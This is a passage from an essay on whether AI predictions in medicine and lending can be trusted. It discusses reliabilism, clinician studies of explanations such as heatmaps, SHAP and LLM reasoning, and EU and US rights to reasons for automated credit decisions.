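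The tests must involve people like those the model will serve. Kourounis and colleagues ask developers to report results from outside the centres where they built the model, to look for groups it serves badly, and to say where its predictions are less reliable. Someone must keep checking the model after release and have the power to suspend it if its performance drops.

Finally, the record should show whether patients do better. An alert may predict infections accurately but add nothing if nurses start treatment before it sounds. Doctors may also ignore a correct prediction or follow a wrong one. For these reasons, London wants trials that compare a model with usual care and measure results that matter to patients.

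### One person and many possible records

A record describes a class of cases, but a patient or borrower wants to know about their own. Suppose that 300 of the lender's past borrowers scored 50 and a third of them defaulted. All had steady incomes but fell short for different reasons.

| Reason for the score of 50 | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and short address history | 100 | 50 |
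| High debt only | 100 | 40 |
| Short address history only | 100 | 10 |

The refused applicant has both problems, so one could put her risk of default at a third, the rate among everyone who scored 50, or at a half, the rate among people with both problems. If she moved to escape a violent partner, the most relevant class might be other people who did the same, but the lender may have records of only two or three. The narrowest class contains only her, and its only record would be whether she repays, which nobody knows yet.

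Philosophers call this the generality problem. As PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* explains, the same belief can come from seeing, from seeing in good conditions, or from seeing in good conditions at a particular place and time. Each process may have a different success rate. Dutant and Olsson examined a statistical rule for choosing between such descriptions. They proved that it either fails to give a definite answer or makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable, which would make the theory pointless.

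Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, proposes measuring reliability over cases with similar inputs and the same kind of output. In one experiment he describes, a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong. By this measure, its answer could still be reliable for an upright school bus, but would not be for an overturned one. Assessing a model's diagnosis of a collapsed lung would mean checking how often the model is right when it gives that diagnosis to similar patients.

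This is a sensible rule, but someone has to decide which similarities matter. Anyone who read the loan formula would see that people can reach a score of 50 with different combinations of debt and address history, and would know to count those combinations separately. Someone who saw only the scores might not know to do this. An explanation can therefore improve the record by suggesting how to divide up the cases.

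### When the world changes

Smart and colleagues use dragonflies to show that a generally reliable process can produce false beliefs. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, but oil polarises light even more strongly, so they sometimes land in it and get stuck. Models can fail in a similar way when conditions change. Buijsman describes systems that forecast product demand accurately until the pandemic began and people suddenly bought face masks and hand gel. Fraud detectors had learned to treat sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, but these purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud.

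Monitoring can catch such changes if someone learns the actual outcomes. A shop learns within days that it ordered too few masks, but a lender may wait years for a borrower to default. If applicants who score 50 became safer borrowers, the lender would not see this in its records unless it approved some of them.

A rare error can also be so serious that a high success rate offers little reassurance. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that a face-matching program might no longer count as reliable after misidentifying one suspect, even if its success rate had hardly changed. Durán traces such errors to evidence of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well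 on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software allowed. Engineers had not properly checked that the old software suited the new rocket. Durán's reply helps explain a failure after it happens, but it is less useful beforehand, when nobody knows which check is missing.

### Reliable predictions and fair decisions

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable prediction can leave the decision open. They give the example of a model that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Doctors who accept the same prediction can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may not need them. However reliable the model is, doctors still have to discuss the options with patients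 or their families.

Smart and colleagues argue that people must also be able to challenge decisions with serious consequences, and that someone must answer for those decisions. A prisoner can't tell a risk-scoring model about circumstances its inputs don't cover. They therefore propose a "moral wrapper" around the model's output, made up of human procedures designed and tested to ensure that people can challenge the decision. In the loan case, a reviewer could hear why the applicant moved and decide that her short address history should not count against her.

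Whether human review works depends on what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do. Buijsman mentions the danger of people rubber-stamping a system's outputs. A reviewer who sees only a score of 50 and a recommendation to refuse has little else to go on. A reviewer who can also read the applicant's file, hear from her and overrule the score can do much more, but would still need to know that address history lowered the score before asking about it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a stronger, political argument that AI in high-stakes uses is legitimate only if it is explainable.

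Blackman and Veerapen find that many arguments for explainability treat using an opaque model as letting it decide alone. They accept the case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not the case against a doctor using an opaque system as one source of evidence among others. The distinction is fair, though it matters less where doctors or loan officers nearly always follow the model.

### Faults that testing can miss

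Rich Caruana and colleagues found a well-known example of a fault that accuracy tests would miss. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients predicted that those with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The records were correct, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent away the people who most needed treatment. The team preferred a readable model to a more accurate neural network because they could correct the weight the readable model gave to asthma.

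London replies that the prediction was right for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. This is true, but more tests on old records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial of the new policy could have revealed it, but only by sending some asthma patients home. The researchers found the problem by reading the model, before anyone was at risk.

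For this reason, even someone who trusts models on their records has a use for explanations. Durán and Jongsma mainly argue that reliability doesn't require transparency, but they also count transparency as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary. Kourounis and colleagues regard explanations as tools that need evaluation themselves and can't replace evidence of benefit. Developers are well placed to use explanations this way. If an explanation wrongly indicates that a model relies on chest tubes, they lose only the time it takes to check, whereas a patient who believed a wrong explanation might refuse a treatment she needs.

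## What explanations do for doctors and patients

For most patients, a doctor reads the model's output and decides what to do about it. Doctors usually can't rerun the model to test an explanation, as a developer could, but they can compare the explanation with the patient, the scan and their own training. Experiments suggest that this sometimes helps them follow good advice, but there is much less evidence that it helps them reject bad advice.

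### Four outcomes that studies run together

An explanation can affect a doctor in four ways. She may say she trusts the model more. She may become more confident in her own diagnosis. She may be right more often because she follows the model's correct advice more readily. And she may catch more of the model's mistakes. Researchers often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about the others.

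*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in recordings from wearable devices. A language model turned the SHAP values for each heartbeat into a short report, for example that the heartbeat's main spike lasted unusually long. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

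Khalid and colleagues conclude that the reports resolve the black-box problem, although they describe the survey as early feedback, not clinical validation. The cardiologists made no diagnoses, and no comparison group saw the predictions without the reports. Both example reports in the paper explain correct predictions by citing features that a cardiologist would check first. So the ratings show that the reports were plausible, but not whether the reports would have improved diagnoses or whether the cardiologists would have noticed a wrong prediction.

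Few researchers test whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. In their review of 51 studies of medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues count only six that tested this directly. Two of the six found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. More of the studies measured trust directly (33) or diagnostic decisions (34), with positive results about 70% of the time for both. About two thirds of all the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

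Better overall accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that doctors catch more mistakes. Suppose a model judges whether each of 100 moles is a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and gets 80 right. There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a right answer is wrong, and one who rejects a wrong answer is right. An explanation could have this effect:

| What the doctor sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct diagnoses |
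|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Prediction and explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The doctor's accuracy rises by 4 points because she agrees with the model more often, but she misses a third of the mistakes she used to catch. A study that uses only correct advice can't detect this, because anything that makes clinicians agree with correct advice will make them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation in its pilot study.

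### Adding an explanation to a good prediction

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare predictions with and without one. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map. The difference between the last two was seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant.

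Two studies of melanoma diagnosis by overlapping teams seem to conflict on whether explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system with 116 clinicians. The system names features dermatologists already look for, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and marks them on the image. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with its explanation too. The last increase was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised the clinicians' trust by about 18% and their confidence by about 12%. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

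Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, ran a similar comparison with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. The researchers suggest that their result differed because their classifier was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and because the dermatologists didn't have to stop and rate their trust and confidence.

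These reasons are plausible, but the results may not conflict. The published significance levels imply that the gain was probably between −1 and 3 percentage points in the 2024 study and between about 0.6 and 5 in the 2025 study, so both are compatible with a gain of 2 points. The effect is also small. Each dermatologist in the 2025 study saw 16 images, so one more correct answer added 6.25 points, and the average gain was less than half a correct answer. The dermatologists had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

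*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a more encouraging result from Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with saliency maps than with a black-box system alone, and they were better at telling the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones. But good results in an experiment may not carry over to a busy hospital. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they used an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work.

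### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in words that a doctor can check line by line. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and everyone diagnosed the same 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group had no help, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model.

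| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

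(The ranges show how the rate varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. It did help compared with the ranked list, which people followed far too readily, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong answers about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

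Step-by-step reasoning had a 7.2-point advantage over a bare diagnosis, partly because GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when asked to reason this way. The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's improved accuracy by looking only at patients for whom every version of the output was equally right or wrong. For these patients, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so it may have helped somewhat, perhaps by persuading people to accept right answers.

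Faulty reasoning did not seem to deter the radiologists. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was faulty, perhaps simply because they recognised the right diagnosis. They also found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, although one improved their accuracy much more than the others, so a hospital could not have chosen the best format by asking them.

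### Faulty models and faulty explanations

The most direct way to test whether clinicians notice a model's errors is to give them a model with a known fault. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues did this in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read about real patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

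Each clinician worked on two cases without help, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common at that age. A clinician who understood the map could have seen that something was wrong.

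| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73.0% accurate unaided. Their accuracy fell by 11 points when they used the biased models, and adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were unaided.

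The experiment is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the researchers assigned the heatmaps at random and knew what was wrong with each model. It is weaker evidence about other explanations. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, and few people would infer from a bright patch over the ribs that the model was using the patient's age. Jabbour stressed that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A sentence such as "this prediction rests mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test one.

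In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted the explanations and left the model intact. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten items that mattered most, such as recent blood glucose readings. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from those set by specialists by an average of 1.14 units when they worked unaided, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

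For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that items appeared with the wrong effects. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four less experienced clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations and not just feeling reassured to have them. But it doesn't show that the faulty explanations misled them, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. A doctor who noticed a nonsensical explanation and sensibly became less confident would have scored lower. With only eight clinicians and ten cases, the experiment is mainly a reason to run a larger one that reports accuracy separately.

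The system's normal explanations may hide faults in the model. After three specialists reviewed early versions, He and colleagues added constraints to prevent explanations that doctors would find unreasonable. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation indicated that this combination had lowered the recommended dose. The researchers regarded this as an error, and their constraint reversed the stated effect. With the constraints, the share of the specialists' own top items that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the new explanation was more plausible but less faithful, and it hid a fault that the doctor needed to know about.

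Smaller studies also suggest that clinicians rely on models too readily. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that ten clinicians complied with a model's predictions about hospital admission 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much even when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians complied more. The explanations may not have caused this over-reliance, because the model's mistakes tended to be on difficult cases, where people are most inclined to accept help. More explanation does not reliably help. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

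The two studies in their review that did find safer decisions both aimed to prevent overreliance, one by deliberately slowing clinicians down and the other by presenting contrasting arguments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes another case in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also found that clinicians sometimes relied on a system too much when its explanations were highly reassuring or when they were short of time.

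### When two methods give different reasons

Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists dislike it when two methods give different reasons for the same prediction, but clinicians may mind less. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The clinicians saw alerts for two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For the other patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

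The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. Most saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and make their own assessment. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Three people warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and 12 said they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. This is understandable, but it means they would trust a tool more for giving plausible explanations, whether or not those explanations were faithful.

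Their tolerance makes sense for an alert, because the response is to go and look at the patient. It would be riskier if the explanation guided treatment, since a doctor who thinks the problem is falling blood pressure may act differently from one who thinks it is breathing. Rahman and colleagues also used only alerts that had turned out to be correct. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, and an odd explanation might be an early sign that it is wrong.

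### Why doctors respond so differently

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from each of 65 ultrasound images. Their estimates were off by an average of 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. Adding an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of scans from the model's training data reduced the average error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The explanations made participants slightly more confident but did not increase their trust in the model or their reliance on it. These average results can hide large differences between individuals.

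Individual reactions varied widely. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates got better and others' got worse. Participants relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, and ignored it when it was less accurate, 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant improvement.

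Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but the people who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were generally those who had improved. This differs from the radiologists, whose ratings did not show which format worked best, but a group of ten is too small to settle the matter.

Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations clashed with the way some participants judge age by eye. Each participant used about eight features of the images during the study. Someone who looks mainly at the brain might learn little from an explanation that matches the shape of the skull. One participant found the explanations very confusing, while another said they improved trust and understanding.

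Experience doesn't reliably predict who benefits in the other studies either. Junior clinicians gained most from the insulin explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, people with more experience examining moles through a magnifying instrument gained slightly more, but the 2025 study found no link with years of practice. Some of the variation between doctors is also due to chance. Twenty of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations, but a single unlucky guess could have put any of them in that group. To find out which of its doctors benefit, a hospital would have to measure their accuracy with and without explanations on many more than 16 images.

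### What reaches the patient

Patients usually hear their doctor's interpretation of a heatmap or a list of SHAP values and rarely see the explanation itself. If explanations raise doctors' confidence more than their accuracy, as in the 2024 melanoma study, patients will hear firmer advice that is no better founded. They can't easily correct for this, because a confident doctor sounds the same whether the confidence comes from the scan or from a persuasive explanation.

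The experiments with clinicians measured the doctor's diagnosis or dose, not what patients understood, whether they made better choices or whether they recovered sooner. None gave patients both right and wrong explanations of their own diagnoses to see which they believed. The closest evidence is the experiment on false trust, in which one-sided explanations often led lay people to think, wrongly, that they understood the model. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain her scan report could easily make the same mistake.

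To study whether patients are willing to use AI, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, interviewed patients and then designed a randomised survey, which drew 2,675 responses. They recruited extra people from minority groups because some groups may be especially distrustful of automated systems. Respondents read about a medical choice in which the researchers varied eight details, such as whether the suspected disease was leukaemia or sleep apnoea and whether AI had proved more accurate. This method can identify information that makes people more willing to choose AI, but not whether that choice would be right, because the cases are hypothetical.

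### What informed consent requires

Before treating a patient, a doctor normally needs her informed consent. The patient must be able to make the decision, make it freely and have the information that matters to it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her baby had a 9% to 10% risk of getting its shoulders stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, believing that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Some US states apply a similar test, while others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

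Patients don't generally need to know how a treatment works to consent to it, which is why they can consent to drugs that nobody fully understands. Suppose a model flags a mole and the doctor recommends removing it. The patient needs to know how likely the mole is to be a melanoma, what the operation involves and what might happen if she waits. She might reasonably want to know how often the model is wrong for people with her skin colour, or whether the doctor would have left the mole alone without the model. A list of the features that raised the model's score would probably matter less to her decision. Whether the doctor has to mention the model at all depends on local law.

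The patient also needs the doctor's reasons for recommending the operation. "The computer highlighted this area" is at best part of an explanation of the model's output, and it doesn't justify surgery. The doctor has to say why removing the mole is better than watching it, and the patient may still prefer to wait if she cares more about avoiding a scar than about a small risk.

A false explanation can harm a patient even when the advice is good. Suppose a model suggests a higher insulin dose for a man with diabetes, relying mainly on his previous doses, but his doctor tells him the increase was due to his evening glucose readings. He might rightly accept the dose but also change his evening meals needlessly. The doctor could instead tell him that a model suggested the dose, how close its suggestions usually come to a specialist's, and why she agrees with this one.

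## What a customer can do with the reasons for a refusal

A borrower who is refused a loan often has only a letter to go on, and her right to anything more depends on where she lives. She also needs to decide what she wants the reasons for, because facts that would help her qualify next time may not help her show that the refusal was a mistake.

### Reasons under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of an online credit application. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to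 intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Scholars disagreed for years about whether this phrase meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general notice. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), settled much of the argument in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. The case is better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after the firm whose automated credit assessment kept a customer from getting a mobile phone contract. The court reasoned that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, so it held that such a firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, concisely and intelligibly. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the firm could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's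 data had been different.

A firm that considers its method a trade secret must put that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The CJEU had also held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. These rules can therefore apply to a bureau even when the lender makes the final decision.

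The word "actually" means that a letter giving the loan applicant's income as the reason for refusal would break the rule, however reasonable it sounded, because her income never affected the outcome.

For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive goes further, with rules that apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender for a review. Górski welcomes the wider scope but finds the right vague, because "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used software to a full set of formulas.

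Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a third right, to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Górski concludes that the article adds nothing for borrowers. It should matter more to people such as job applicants.

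Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. An amending regulation in July postponed other parts of the Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list Article 86 among the changes. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore probably has little practical effect until then.

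### Reasons under American law

Applicants refused credit in the US have been entitled to reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a notice of the "principal reasons" for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Shanklin and colleagues write that these notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants learn where they fell short or spot an error.

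The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that the duty to give reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but withdrew them in 2025. In 2026 it also removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The statute, the notice requirement and the official interpretation still stand. Under that interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The withdrawal therefore gives a lender with a complicated model no new excuse for an inaccurate notice.

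A notice can meet these rules and still draw the applicant's attention away from the most useful fact. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with one approved profile, using a version of SHAP, and giving the factors with the largest values as the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues test this method on an invented applicant. Her short credit history and heavy card use add 4 points to her risk score only because they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

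| Factor | SHAP value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | **3** | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

SHAP splits the 4 shared points equally, so a notice that lists two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. But reducing her card use alone would help the customer more than fixing either of those. If the lender had recorded her card use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

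Ranking reasons by what each would achieve alone does not always work, because in the original loan case both the debt and the address history would score zero.

### Qualifying next time or challenging the refusal

A refused customer can contest the decision or seek recourse, which means following advice on how to get a better result. Huang and Grote point out that recourse assumes cooperation, since the applicant trusts both the decision and the advice. Contesting a decision usually sets the applicant and the lender against each other, because the lender may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes.

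In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) add the condition that good recourse should lead the applicant both to get the loan and to repay it. Moving her debt into a relative's name would lower the debt figure used in the formula, but it would not make her more likely to keep up the payments.

The facts that help a customer qualify for a loan can differ from those that help her contest a refusal. A borrower can act on advice about her debt. If she learns that she would have got the loan if she were a man, she can't change that, but it would be powerful evidence for a complaint. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. Much of the disagreement about explanations is about which of these a customer needs.

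### The smallest change that would have been enough

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, for example that a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining automated decisions this way in 2017. A program can find such a statement without looking inside the model, by searching for an altered application x′ that minimises

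λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered application and her real one. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result is the application closest to hers that would have succeeded.

For the refused loan applicant, we can measure the distance to another application by the number of features changed. Only two of the eight possible applications would be approved. One has a steady income, low debt and a long address history, which takes two changes. The other has low debt and a long address history but no steady income, which takes three. The program picks the nearer one, and the lender can write, "If your debt had been low and your address history long, we would have approved your loan."

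This is short and true, and unlike her SHAP values, it shows that she has to change both things. But the result depends on how the lender sets up the search. Some programs change only one feature at a time to keep the explanation simple, and here they would find no successful application. A program that looked for a score of exactly 60 would choose the other successful application, which scores 60, over the nearer one, which scores 90. She could read that result as advice to give up her steady income.

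Even a good counterfactual doesn't give a customer a plan for getting approved. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that counterfactuals often ignore how one feature affects another. For example, if the applicant moved somewhere cheaper to pay off her debt, her address history would start again. She could stay put and pay the debt slowly, but by then the lender might have changed its formula.

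Wachter and colleagues also hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote show why a single counterfactual is seldom enough. In their example, an employer rejects a job applicant, Kenji, but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience. It would also have hired him if he were white. A program looking for the smallest change might report only the first counterfactual. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the second, because his race should not have counted.

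Checking for every such fault can take many tests. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changes to combinations of features as well as to single ones, and ten yes/no features can be changed in 1,023 ways. If the employer chooses which results to disclose, it can pick the harmless ones.

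### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gave the most detailed account of how explanations might expose mistakes. People know a good deal about how the world works, so an explanation that conflicts with what they know may reveal an error.

Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a well-known set of German credit records. They trained a decision tree that refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME pointed the same way, since it counted a larger request in the applicant's favour. Most people would call this absurd. (The researchers picked the most striking refusal they could find, from a deliberately overgrown tree. It was right about 68% of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

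They then ask what such a conflict proves if common sense is right. They define a correct decision by the lender's own standard. Let p(x) be the true share of people with features x who repay, and τ the minimum share the lender accepts. The correct decision is to approve if p(x) is greater than τ. The model can go wrong because it only estimates p(x).

Suppose two applicants are so alike that they should get the same decision, and the model approves one and refuses the other. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which x is a single number between 0 and 1, the true chance of repaying is exactly x, and the lender requires more than 50%. The model's estimate is 2x up to the halfway point and 2 − 2x after it. Two similar applicants might then look like this:

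| x | True chance of repaying | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | Refuse | 40% | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | Refuse | 52% | Approve |

The refused applicant could rightly object that someone almost identical got a loan. But the lender's mistake was to approve the other person.

If an explanation shows that the model's estimate moves in the wrong direction as a factor changes, that is even weaker evidence that the decision was wrong. At x = 0.6, the model's estimate of the chance of repaying falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. An accurate LIME explanation would show this, and the applicant would be right to find it strange. But the model approves everyone with an x between 0.5 and 0.7, and all of them deserve approval, so its wrong estimates lead to no wrong decisions in that range.

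The third result is about anchors, which are conditions that keep a decision the same whatever else varies. High debt is an anchor in the loan formula, since nobody with high debt gets a loan. If a steady income and a long address history ought to be enough for a loan, the formula is wrong to refuse people who have both but also have high debt. This doesn't show that the formula is wrong about the refused applicant, because her address history is short.

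Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations and common sense together can prove only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. They consider this a weak reason to reverse a decision, because most models make errors somewhere.

The conclusion has an exception when a correct rule covers the applicant herself, such as "anyone with a steady income should get this loan". The refusal would then be wrong, but she could show this from the rule and the refusal alone, without an explanation. She could also succeed by comparing herself with a near-identical neighbour if the lender insisted that it was right to approve the neighbour. The conflict in the German example doesn't prove that the applicant deserved a loan, but it should surely meet Huang and Grote's lower standard and trigger a review.

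### What it means if 30 models out of 100 would approve

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, lead it to reverse a refusal. They propose predictive multiplicity (similarly accurate models disagree about the same applicant), wrong data, and evidence that the model overlooked.

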